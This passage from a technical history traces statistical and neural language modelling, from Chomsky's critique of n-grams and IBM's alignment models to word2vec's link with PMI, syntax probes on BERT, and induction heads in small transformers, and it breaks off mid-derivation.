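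After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. The computer scientist Peter Norvig later repeated the test with a cruder model that had no word classes and added a constant to its counts. He trained it on books published between 1800 and 1954 to make sure that the text did not contain Chomsky's sentence. Norvig reports in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that the grammatical sentence was still about 10,000 times as probable as its reversal. He also found that every pair of neighbouring words in the two sentences had already appeared in print.

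These results refute Chomsky's claim about what statistical models can output, but they don't show what such models contain. Both models gave the same sentence the higher probability, though Pereira's had classes that could act as rough parts of speech and Norvig's had only word pairs. Probability is also different from grammaticality. Norvig notes that both of Chomsky's sentences are far less probable than "Effective green products sell well", and a model's probabilities alone don't show whether a sentence is improbable because it is ungrammatical or because it makes little sense. Generative linguists have continued to dispute that the probabilities of word strings can support a theory of grammar, including Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018).

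### Words that depend on distant words

Chomsky had a better argument against n-gram models. We say "I never fiddle with electrical equipment" but "She never fiddles with electrical equipment", and the verb must still agree with the subject if we put twenty copies of "ever" after "never". An n-gram model that predicts each word from the previous four then can't use the subject to choose the verb's form.

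A somewhat richer machine can solve this problem by entering one internal state after a singular subject and another after a plural one, and staying there until the verb arrives. Chomsky argued that no machine with a fixed number of states could handle all of English either. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011), a history of the field, explains why. English allows a clause inside another clause, as in "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S can be any sentence, including another of the same form. The machine has to remember each open clause until that clause ends, as with nested brackets, so unlimited nesting needs unlimited memory. Church notes, however, that it is hard to find real text with more than two or three levels of such nesting.

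This argument implies that any system that gets agreement right across long distances, however it was designed, must carry the subject's number forward in some form. But the system can still be statistical. Norvig accepts Chomsky's criticism of word chains and replies that researchers have long attached probabilities to grammars that build trees.

### IBM's self-organizing systems

Frederick Jelinek, who co-invented Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, led a speech recognition group at IBM. According to Manning's *History of Natural Language Processing*, the group defined and named the modern language model in 1975. The competing approach was to program in expert knowledge. Some entrants did this in a 1970s contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, using facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the product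 of an unseen sequence of states. These models learn from data how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each sound. According to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the statistical entrants won.

IBM's researchers called their programs "self-organizing". Jelinek is usually credited with the remark that the speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) traces the remark to the group's early support for what people now call end-to-end learning, in which the system learns its own intermediate steps from data.

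The group then applied the same approach to translation. To translate a French sentence f, its method imagines that someone first wrote an English sentence e and that it then got garbled into French. The program looks for the e that maximises

p(e) × p(f | e).

The first factor is an ordinary language model, which gives fluent English a higher probability. The IBM models estimate the second from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, assuming that each French word came from one English word or from a special empty word. The set of links between the words is called the alignment. The training text doesn't include these links, so EM is used to infer them.

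For example, suppose the entire collection is "the house" / "la maison" and "the flower" / "la fleur". The simplest IBM model ignores word order. If we leave out the empty word, the model starts by treating every French word as equally likely to come from every English word, then revises its estimates as follows.

| Round | "la" from "the" | "maison" from "the" | "la" from "house" | "maison" from "house" |
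| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

"La" appears in both sentence pairs that contain "the", so the model links these two words more strongly in the first round. This weakens the link between "la" and "house" and strengthens the link between "maison" and "house". With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct links approach one.

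IBM's program was not given a dictionary, but a reader can extract one from its finished table and see which words it linked in a given sentence. These alignments are readable because IBM's researchers decided beforehand that a link would mean "this word came from that one", and EM only filled in the values. Training a neural network also fills in values, but for weights to which nobody has assigned a meaning. IBM's system had legible parts and ran a procedure its designers had written down, though its tables were far too large for a short description.

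Church cites an analysis of some 16,500 papers that dates the field's turn to statistics to 1988, when IBM published an early paper on translation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (Church and Mercer, 1993) described a resurgence of the statistical methods of the 1950s. Wilks (1994), a critic of IBM's work on translation, agreed that Chomsky's argument from improbable word strings did not count against it. IBM wanted good translations and did not need a probability that separated grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

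### Translating only proper phrases

By the early 2000s, the best statistical translation systems used phrases of several words, and researchers had to decide which word sequences should count as phrases. A linguist would accept "the old house" because it forms a single branch of a sentence's syntax tree, but would reject "house the". Some researchers had proposed keeping only phrases that pass this test, which would exclude a lot of apparent junk.

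Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, compared translators with and without this restriction. They trained them on 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament, mostly to translate from German to English. The unrestricted translator took its phrases from IBM-style word alignments, accepting any pair of word sequences, one in each language, whose words were linked only to each other. The restricted translator kept such a pair only if, in both languages, the phrase was a single branch of the sentence's tree as drawn by an automatic parser. Everything else was the same, including the trigram language model and the program that searched for the best translation.

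The restriction lowered quality as measured by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation. With 320,000 sentence pairs and a limit of four words per phrase, the restriction also cut the number of phrase pairs from about 3.15 million to 373,000.

Koehn and colleagues tested whether the grammatical phrases were better but too few. They kept all the phrases and gave extra weight to the grammatical ones, either by counting them twice or by giving them a bonus during translation. Neither change helped significantly, and penalising the grammatical phrases did no significant harm.

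The German "es gibt" literally means "it gives", but the right translation is usually "there is". The restriction loses this translation because neither expression is a single branch of a tree. Phrases such as "with regard to" have complicated trees but often translate as one word.

The parsers make mistakes, and requiring a single branch in both languages is strict, so the experiment doesn't rule out other uses of grammar in translation. Phrases of up to three words were also enough for top performance. Chiang (2005) took this to mean that longer phrases are too rare in the data to help, which leaves a phrase-based translator with little information about how the larger parts of a sentence fit together.

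Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every successful system contains textbook grammar. Entries such as "es gibt" / "there is" are easy to understand, but a researcher who searched the larger table only for grammatical phrases would have accounted for about an eighth of it.

### Letting a parser split its own categories

The parsers of this period often used a probabilistic context-free grammar, which gives a probability to each rule for expanding a category, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". The usual categories are too broad. For example, if subjects and objects are both noun phrases, the grammar can't express that "he" is common as a subject and "him" as an object. In 2003, Dan Klein and Christopher Manning improved such a grammar by splitting its categories by hand, using their knowledge of linguistics.

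In *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation* (2006), Petrov, Barrett and colleagues had a program choose the splits. It learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences for which people had drawn the trees, and started with 98 categories and intermediate symbols. In each round, the program split every symbol in two, randomly changed the probabilities by about one percent so that the two copies could develop differently, and retrained the grammar with EM. It then estimated how much worse the grammar would fit the training trees without each split, and undid the least useful half of the splits.

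After six rounds, the grammar had 1,043 symbols. Without merging, it would have had 6,273 and been no more accurate. The program also mixed each subcategory's probabilities with a small share of the average for its parent category, much as Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes estimates from long and short contexts.

The original grammar found about 60 percent of the phrases in a set of development sentences. The final grammar scored 90.2 percent on test sentences of up to 40 words. This score combines the share of the correct phrases that the grammar found with the share of its proposed phrases that were correct. Klein and Manning's hand-split grammar scored about 86 percent.

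Petrov and colleagues then found that the program had divided personal pronouns into three groups, whose most common members were "It, He, I", "it, he, they" and "it, them, him". These are roughly subject pronouns at the start of a sentence, other subject pronouns, and object pronouns. It first separated determiners like "this" and "that" from those like "the" and "a". Later rounds separated "some" and "all" from "this" and "that", and "the" from "a". Proper nouns ended up with 62 subcategories and the comma with only one.

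Some groups would be odd as grammatical categories but make sense for newspaper text. One group of proper nouns had "New", "San" and "Wall" as its most common members, and another had "York", "Francisco" and "Street". The program had separated words that come first in a name from words that come later. Kneser–Ney smoothing uses a similar fact about "Francisco".

Splits in larger phrases were harder to explain. Possessive phrases had one subcategory for people and countries and another for organisations, because people and countries more often possess the subject of a sentence, while organisations more often possess the object. Other subcategories passed information between distant parts of a tree, and Petrov and colleagues could explain only some examples of these.

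People had drawn the training trees and chosen the original categories, so the program refined a grammar rather than discovering one. The interpretations also came mainly from inspecting the most frequent words and rules in each subcategory, and the less frequent ones may not fit the same pattern. Separate training runs produced very similar grammars, however, so the splits were not accidents of the random starting changes. The program also recovered most of the distinctions that Klein and Manning had described three years earlier, so in this case people had published much of the structure before anyone found it in a learned system.

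### What the victory of statistics implies

By the mid-1990s, statistical methods were clearly winning out over rules in engineering. Norvig quotes the linguist Steven Abney, who wrote in 1996 that researchers who couldn't use statistical terms persuasively risked "being mistaken for kitchen help" at the field's annual banquet. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before he switched to statistical methods, and he saw nobody switch the other way.

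Abney also thought probabilities described language itself better than on–off rules did. He imagined a fifteenth-century Englishman who orders ale in the same pub every day while English vowels are shifting. If each person's grammar had an on–off switch for the change, the man might one day get eel because his switch had flipped a day before the publican's. With probabilities, the change can happen gradually over two centuries. If Abney is right, a network that learns from text might contain recognisable grammatical distinctions in graded form, and a researcher who looks for switches could miss them.

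Church, who had helped bring statistics back, gave a more modest explanation for the success of statistical methods. His generation had picked "low hanging fruit", the many facts about language that depend on nearby words. Attempts to handle the rare cases that depend on distant words tended to cause more errors than they fixed. On this account, the winning programs of the 1990s lacked deeper grammatical structure because adding it didn't improve results with the tasks and tools of the time. Their success is therefore poor evidence about what a much better system would contain.

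Church saw the field swinging between rationalism and empiricism every twenty years or so, and suggested that rationalism might return in the 2010s. In the 2011 paper, he also expected translation research to use "richer and richer linguistic representations". Instead, as Church and Liberman acknowledge, the next generation turned to neural networks, and many of its researchers preferred end-to-end systems to designed representations. The forecast was wrong about what engineers would build into their systems, but researchers would have to examine the networks to find out whether they had learned richer representations anyway.

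At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky complained that researchers had adopted a novel notion of scientific success, which counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as an achievement even when it brought no understanding. Norvig replied that accurate description has always been a large part of science. He thought Chomsky was really objecting to what the statistician Leo Breiman called algorithmic modelling, which fits a complicated function to data without expecting the function's form to match the process that produced the data. Norvig conceded that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but he thought people could learn from where a model succeeds and fails, and from how it improves with more data.

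That kind of study may not identify the procedure, as with the two sorting programs that agreed on every list without repeats. Norvig himself gives a similar example. If n judges all shake hands with each other, the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the number of handshakes. A table of answers for zero to nine judges gives the same results over that range, but it has no entry for ten.

Norvig also gave a reason to expect long descriptions. Chomsky had doubted that a child could learn a billion parameters in a childhood of only a hundred million seconds. Norvig answered that a learner can set many parameters at once, and that adults know billions of facts about their language, such as that an important football match is "the big game" and not "the large game". No short set of rules will produce all such facts, so a system that knows them must store a lot of detail, even if some parts of it follow simple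 rules.

Sutton drew the broadest conclusion, that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, made progress for a while, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. He added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

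The historical cases support the first claim much better than the second. They compare ways of building a system, and the result doesn't show what the winning system computes. Sutton wanted methods that could discover structure as people do. In parsing, the learned grammar beat the hand-split one by about four points, but it contained most of the hand-made distinctions. In translation, the winning system largely did without hand-built structure, and most of the useful phrases crossed the boundaries that linguists would have drawn.

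In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's account of the contests themselves. He argued that the winning systems still relied on human knowledge, which had moved into the choice of network design and training data. Image networks, for example, can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed their first layers to treat all positions alike. A familiar procedure inside a network may therefore be partly due to the people who designed the network. Transformers have attention heads because people wanted a way to move information between positions in a text, which makes it less surprising that training turns some of these heads into induction heads.

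Manning's lecture similarly distinguishes language from whatever processes it. Language is a system of symbols, but that doesn't mean the brain works by manipulating symbols, or that engineers should build machines that do. Conversely, a network that only multiplies and adds numbers can still carry out a procedure with symbolic steps. Researchers found such a procedure in the network that solved the same-or-different puzzle after they rotated its axes.

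## Linguistic structure found in neural networks, 2013 to 2025

From 2013, researchers could look for such procedures in networks trained on large amounts of raw text. The first clear match was with a statistic that computational linguists had used for more than twenty years.

### word2vec and the table of word associations

The program word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors can answer questions such as "Paris is to France as what is to Japan?" The program was very popular, but nobody could say exactly what its training computed until Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked it out for the most widely used version in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

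Training uses pairs of a word and one of its neighbours in the text. Each word w has one vector, each neighbour c has another, and their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how well the two go together. For every real pair, the program makes k fake ones by keeping the word and drawing neighbours at random according to their frequency. It then adjusts the vectors to tell real pairs from fake ones, using σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to turn a dot product x into the probability that a pair is real.

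Let n(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, n(w) and n(c) the numbers of pairs containing each word, and N the number of real pairs altogether. The random draws produce about k × n(w) × n(c)/N fake copies of the pair, so the pair contributes

n(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × n(w) × n(c)/N × log σ(−x)

to the total that training tries to maximise. This expression is largest when σ(x) equals the share of real copies among all copies of the pair, which means that e^x equals the number of real copies divided by the number of fake ones. Taking logarithms gives

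x = log [n(w, c) × N/(n(w) × n(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced to language processing around 1990. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "Canada" occurs in 1,000 of a million pairs and "snow" in 2,000. They would occur together twice by chance. If they actually occur together 20 times, their PMI is log(20/2) = log 10, or about 2.3. With k = 5, there are ten fake copies of the pair, and the best dot product is log(20/10) = log 2, or about 0.69.

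Training word2vec approximately factorises a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Each entry is the pair's PMI minus log k, and training adjusts the word and neighbour vectors so that their dot products approximate these entries. Word2vec therefore approximates a known statistic, but the individual numbers in its vectors need not mean anything, because rotating all the vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged.

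The derivation assumes that training can set every dot product independently. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that this requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are words, although later analysis relaxed the assumptions. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their longest vectors had 1,000 entries, so the program could only approximate the dot products. Its objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. With k = 1, the objective ended 31 percent away from its best possible value using 100 entries, and 7 percent away using 1,000. For pairs that never occur, the formula gives minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce.

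Levy and Goldberg also used the table directly, after replacing its negative entries with zeros. This came within 0.0001 percent of the best possible value and did about as well as word2vec on word similarity. But on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got up to 63 percent correct and the table at most 47 percent. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec benefited from its emphasis on frequent pairs, since these analogies depend on common words like "the" and "had". If so, some of word2vec's ability came from how its solution differed from the optimum, and the formula describes only the optimum.

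This explanation took about a year, compared with eleven years for Kneser–Ney smoothing, and it is still used, for example in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024). But word2vec is relatively easy to explain because it has no layers between its vectors and its output, so Levy and Goldberg could find the optimum by setting a derivative to zero.

### Networks that chose their own sentence trees

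Some networks of the 2010s built a vector for a sentence by merging two neighbouring words or phrases at a time, in the order given by a tree. Several groups had the network learn which tree to use, training it only on a task that requires understanding the sentence. These networks often did better than similar ones that used trees from a conventional parser, so they might have learned a better grammar than linguists had found.

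Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, examined the trees produced by two such designs, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN. They trained each design five times, from different random starting points, on nearly a million pairs of sentences. The network had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They then measured how closely each design's trees matched those of the Penn Treebank and how closely the trees from the five runs matched each other. A score of 100 means identical trees.

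| Source of the trees | Match with the Penn Treebank | Match between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on a parser's trees | 53.4 | 71.5 |
| ST-Gumbel | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Random merging | 21.3 | 32.6 |

RL-SPINN was consistent only because it nearly always merged the first two words and then added the others one by one, from left to right. ST-Gumbel merged the first two words in 77 percent of sentences, whatever they were, and usually joined a negation to the next word, producing phrases such as "not at" from "not at all". Williams and colleagues knew of no theory of syntax or meaning that these trees would fit.

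ST-Gumbel's unfamiliar trees probably did not reflect a new grammar. If the model had discovered one, its separate runs should have found roughly the same grammar, just as separate runs of Petrov and colleagues' parser split grammatical categories in roughly the same way.

The experiment is weak evidence about networks trained on tasks that depend more on grammar. Williams and colleagues gave one network fixed trees and found that it scored 68.2 percent on the task with a parser's trees, 68.2 percent with balanced trees that ignored the words, and 68.0 percent with random trees. Correct trees barely affected the score, so training did not push the network toward them. Predicting words depends more on grammar, because a model that loses track of the subject will sometimes predict "are" where the text has "is".

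### Probing BERT for trees

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. It is a masked language model, meaning that it was trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT does not output syntax trees, so researchers looked for them by probing. They ran sentences through the trained network, recorded its activations, and trained a small separate model, the probe, to predict a linguistic property from those activations.

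Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it stands next to "was". Their probe is a single matrix B. They trained B so that, for two words with activations h₁ and h₂, the squared length of B(h₁ − h₂) is as close as possible to the number of links between the words.

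Squared distances suit trees because we can give every link its own axis and move one unit along it whenever we cross that link. Two words then differ by one unit on the axis of each link between them, so their squared distance is the number of those links. To draw a tree from the probe's output, a program connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance.

The method recovered much of the tree structure from BERT and from ELMo, an earlier network, but not from simple baselines such as vectors that ignore context. Oliver's Notes, a personal website, reports that 79.8 percent of the links were correct for the smaller BERT model and 82.5 percent for the larger one. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt shows sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The recovered trees keep the subject and verb close together but also attach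 "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do.

The probe learns from trees that people drew, so it might learn to parse by itself instead of finding trees in BERT. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe does much better on the real task than on the control task, its success probably comes more from the activations than from its own capacity to memorise.

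A probe can also pick up the wrong information. In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and the probes produced significantly worse trees. They had apparently been using meaning to predict structure.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. If a probe could read a sorted list from a network's activations, for example, we would not know which sorting method produced it or whether later layers used it. Finding that out takes an intervention such as activation patching.

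### The dispute over BERT's pipeline

Older language software often worked in stages. It labelled the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same person or thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that information about these stages appears in roughly the same order from BERT's lower layers to its higher ones.

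For each of eight tasks, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes on the larger BERT model, which has 24 layers. The first probe used only the input vectors, and each later probe could use one more layer. They calculated an "expected layer" for each task by averaging the layer numbers, weighting each by how much the score improved when that layer became available. For example, if the score rises by 10 points with layer 1, 5 with layer 2 and 5 with layer 10, the expected layer is (10 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 10)/20 = 3.5. The expected layer was low for parts of speech and higher for the later stages of the pipeline.

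The order held on average but not in every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. Probes with access to higher layers identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, and the label then changed to an organisation, the sports team. A strict pipeline could not revise an earlier decision in this way.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. The expected layer followed the pipeline's order closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Tenney and colleagues' other measure, the average layer weighted by how much a probe used each one, had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be due to chance with eight tasks.

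Niu and colleagues also objected to averaging layer numbers. A task whose improvements are spread evenly over 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, so it looks more advanced than a task solved near the bottom, even though its information is found throughout the network. Improvements were the most spread out for the tasks late in the pipeline. For six of the eight tasks, the largest improvement came with the first layer.

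Niu and colleagues then built a probe that records which layers and words it relies on, and trained it from 20 random starting points on each of ten other tasks. The probe relied on lower layers for tasks about surface facts, such as the length of the sentence. Without those tasks, the correlation between layer and pipeline order fell from 0.50 to 0.13, so syntax did not clearly come before meaning. The words the probe relied on varied less than the layers. To determine a sentence's tense, for example, it relied on the verb or its ending.

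Niu and colleagues found the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive, because the data fitted equally well with BERT handling surface facts, syntax and meaning in parallel throughout its layers. They also called the idea of a classical pipeline a naive view of history. The pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities forward instead of settling them at each stage, and strict pipelines became popular only around 1980. On that account, BERT's revised reading of "Toronto" is closer to the pioneers' approach than to the textbook pipeline. Researchers who compare a network with a known algorithm can therefore misunderstand the algorithm as well as the network.

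### Inside–outside parsing

A probe gives stronger evidence about a procedure if it finds the intermediate values as well as the result. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the intermediate values of the inside–outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979 for grammars that give each rule a probability.

The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that category A, such as a noun phrase, expands into exactly the words from position i to position j. The algorithm starts with single words and works up to longer phrases:

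α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × α(B, i, m) × α(C, m + 1, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of categories B and C and every position m where the phrase could divide. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of the rest of the sentence with a gap of category A in that place, and the algorithm computes it from the whole sentence downwards. Multiplying α by β shows how well a phrase of category A fits both its own words and the words around it.

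The same numbers can predict a hidden word. If the word at position i is missing, the probability of filling the gap with w is proportional to

Σ β(A, i, i) × P(A → w),

where the sum runs over the parts of speech A. In "the ___ sleeps", nouns fit the gap well, so each noun gets a share that depends on how common it is among nouns. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method predicts hidden words better than inside–outside when the text really does come from such a grammar.

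Zhao and colleagues also designed a transformer that runs the algorithm exactly. It needs one attention head per layer for each grammatical category, and a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 categories. The smaller BERT model has 12 heads per layer. They reduced the number of heads per layer to 15 by keeping only the most frequent categories and compressing the calculation. The reduced model's trees scored 71 percent against the Treebank's, compared with 79 percent for the exact algorithm.

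To find out what training produces, they trained BERT-like models on artificial sentences generated from the English grammar. The sentences had realistic structure but no meaning, so the probes could not use meaning as a shortcut. A probe recovered trees from a 12-layer model with a score of 74 percent, compared with 82 percent for the algorithm and less than 41 percent for a probe given only the input vectors. Another probe estimated the algorithm's phrase probabilities. On real Treebank sentences, its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word phrases and 0.77 for ten-word phrases.

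Zhao and colleagues also ran a control task, in which a linear probe had to predict random labels. From the ninth layer, the probe predicted how the depth of the tree changes from word to word with 80 percent accuracy, and the random labels with 60 percent. From the input vectors, it scored 61 percent on the real task and 76 percent on the random labels. The network's layers had therefore made the structure of the sentence easier to extract and the identity of the words harder to extract.

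The trained models probably do not run the algorithm the way the hand-designed transformer does. That design builds phrases one length at a time and needs 2L − 1 layers for a sentence of L words, so three layers would be enough only for sentences of two words. Yet a trained model with three layers predicted hidden words as well as the one with 12, and the probe recovered trees from it almost as well. The models seem to compute values close to the algorithm's in fewer layers, but the probes do not show how. Zhao and colleagues did not swap activations to check whether the predictions depend on these values. Their proof covers only masked prediction, and they left models that predict the next word, such as GPT, for future research.

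### Boleda's synthesis

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that both sides were partly right in the old debate between rules and statistics, drawing on later work, much of which did change activations. Symbolic theories describe language with discrete categories, such as singular and plural. Distributed approaches spread each property over many numbers, which suits vaguer distinctions, such as the one between "fast" and "swift". Language has both kinds of property, sometimes within a single phenomenon such as subject-verb agreement. "A student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "A group of students are crossing the street" is acceptable because the group consists of several people.

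Neural networks can handle both graded and discrete information. The sigmoid function σ, for example, gives graded outputs for inputs near zero and outputs close to 0 or 1 for inputs far from it. Boleda claims that training on language makes use of this flexibility, so that networks come to represent some grammatical properties in a nearly discrete form. She counts a mechanism as near-discrete if a small, interpretable part of the network plays a causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information.

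One of Boleda's examples comes from a translation network that predates transformers. Anthony Bau and colleagues changed the activation of one neuron while the network translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into French. The verb changed from the past tense, "a appuyé", to the present, "appuie". This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the output depended on the neuron. Boleda also cites a circuit in the multilingual model Gemma 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects in both English and Spanish.

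Boleda's most detailed example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the model from copying the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. These steps are easy to follow, but they differ from the explanation a linguist would give, which is that John is the subject and English would use "himself" if he were also the recipient. In Boleda's account, no head identifies the subject.

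Boleda acknowledges that when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the circuit still partly worked because other heads took over. She also acknowledges a manual study of GPT-2 small, which found that about 90 percent of its attention heads respond to several unrelated things. She argues that the remaining 10 percent are still significant because nothing in the design forces any head to specialise. She concedes that her definition of near-discreteness is fuzzy.

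Some linguists are also looking for common ground. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), which cites Boleda, argues that language models and the generative theories of Chomsky's tradition are more compatible than they appear. But an earlier objection from the symbolic side still applies to Boleda's paper. *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (2023) accepts that learning language from the bottom up works, but argues that the resulting models cannot explain how language works because their internal units are not symbols.

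Researchers explained both the translation neuron and the name-copying circuit and confirmed their roles by intervening on them, which counts against a strong version of this objection. The objection is stronger for whole models, because a few readable mechanisms for tense, agreement and names leave most of a model's predictions unexplained. Boleda's examples come mostly from grammar, where symbolic theories were already most successful, and she describes word meaning as much more distributed.

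## Smoothing estimators found inside small transformers, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can test a network against a known estimator more strictly if they invent the language. They choose a random process, generate strings of symbols from it, and train a small transformer to predict the next symbol. Since they know the process, they can often calculate the best possible predictions. They can also compare the network's attention with the steps of a particular estimator. Much of this work builds on the induction head.

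### How an induction head works

When a text starts to repeat itself, an induction head predicts that the repetition will continue. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the circuit, found in transformers with two attention layers and no layers of neurons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head continues with "sat on the mat".

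An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" in "cat sat" holds both its own token and the fact that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the induction head searches for earlier positions whose previous token was "cat". It finds "sat" and copies it to the output, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. With only one layer, the position of "sat" would hold no information about "cat" when the search took place.

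The n-gram models of earlier decades counted words in a training text. An induction head uses only the current input and applies the same rule whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, for which counts from the training text would be useless. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability.

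Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the improvement at late positions also occurred. When they changed the transformer's design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they called it circumstantial.

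### From single symbols to pairs

Copying is easy when the current token has always been followed by the same token. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when several different tokens have followed it. They trained two-layer transformers on strings from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The chains usually had two or three possible symbols. They drew new probabilities for every string, with all possible sets of probabilities equally likely, so a network had to estimate them from the string itself.

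Suppose the current symbol is 2, and earlier 2s were followed once by 1 and three times by 3. If an induction head weights those four successors equally, it averages them and outputs their relative frequencies, 1/4 for symbol 1 and 3/4 for symbol 3. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this process is Laplace's add-one rule, which gives 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 to symbols 1, 2 and 3. The two estimates grow closer as the string gets longer, and the trained transformers came close to the optimal loss.

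The models learned in stages. At first a model gave every symbol the same probability. It quickly learned to predict from how often each symbol had occurred in the string, then hardly improved for a long time. Finally the loss dropped suddenly as the model switched to the statistics of pairs of adjacent symbols. Shannon's approximations to English follow the same sequence. By the end of training, heads in the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and heads in the second attended to symbols that had followed the current one, as an induction head requires.

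The single-symbol stage seems to have delayed the learning of pair statistics. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training strings so that symbol frequencies carried no information, the models learned pair statistics much faster, even when tested on the original kind of string. On strings where each symbol depends on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer passed through four stages, the last of which used triple statistics, while transformers with one head per layer did no better than pair statistics.

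Every training string came from a new chain, so memorising was not an option. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that this matters, because the same training objective can also lead to memorising. Their transformers estimated probabilities from the string only if both the network and the training set were above a certain size, and otherwise memorised the patterns they had trained on.

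### Copying and matching

These accounts treat the induction head as a counter of exact matches. Engineers had given up on plain counting because long contexts rarely repeat, and the same problem arises inside a single string. Five symbols form 25 possible pairs, so a given pair occurs about two or three times in a string of 64. D'Angelo and colleagues showed how the circuit can also smooth its counts.

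Suppose the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. The copying layer has k heads. One copies the previous symbol, another copies the symbol two places back, and so on, so every position holds its own symbol and the k symbols before it. The matching layer has one head, which compares the last k symbols of the string with the k symbols before each earlier position. Each match in the same place adds a fixed β to that position's attention score. Since attention exponentiates its scores, each match multiplies the position's weight by w = e^β. When k = 2, a position has weight w² if both symbols match, w if one matches, and 1 if neither does.

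The head then averages the symbols at all these positions. Let W(m) be the total weight of the positions that hold symbol m, and W the total weight of all positions. If there is no start token, the prediction is

p(m) = W(m)/W.

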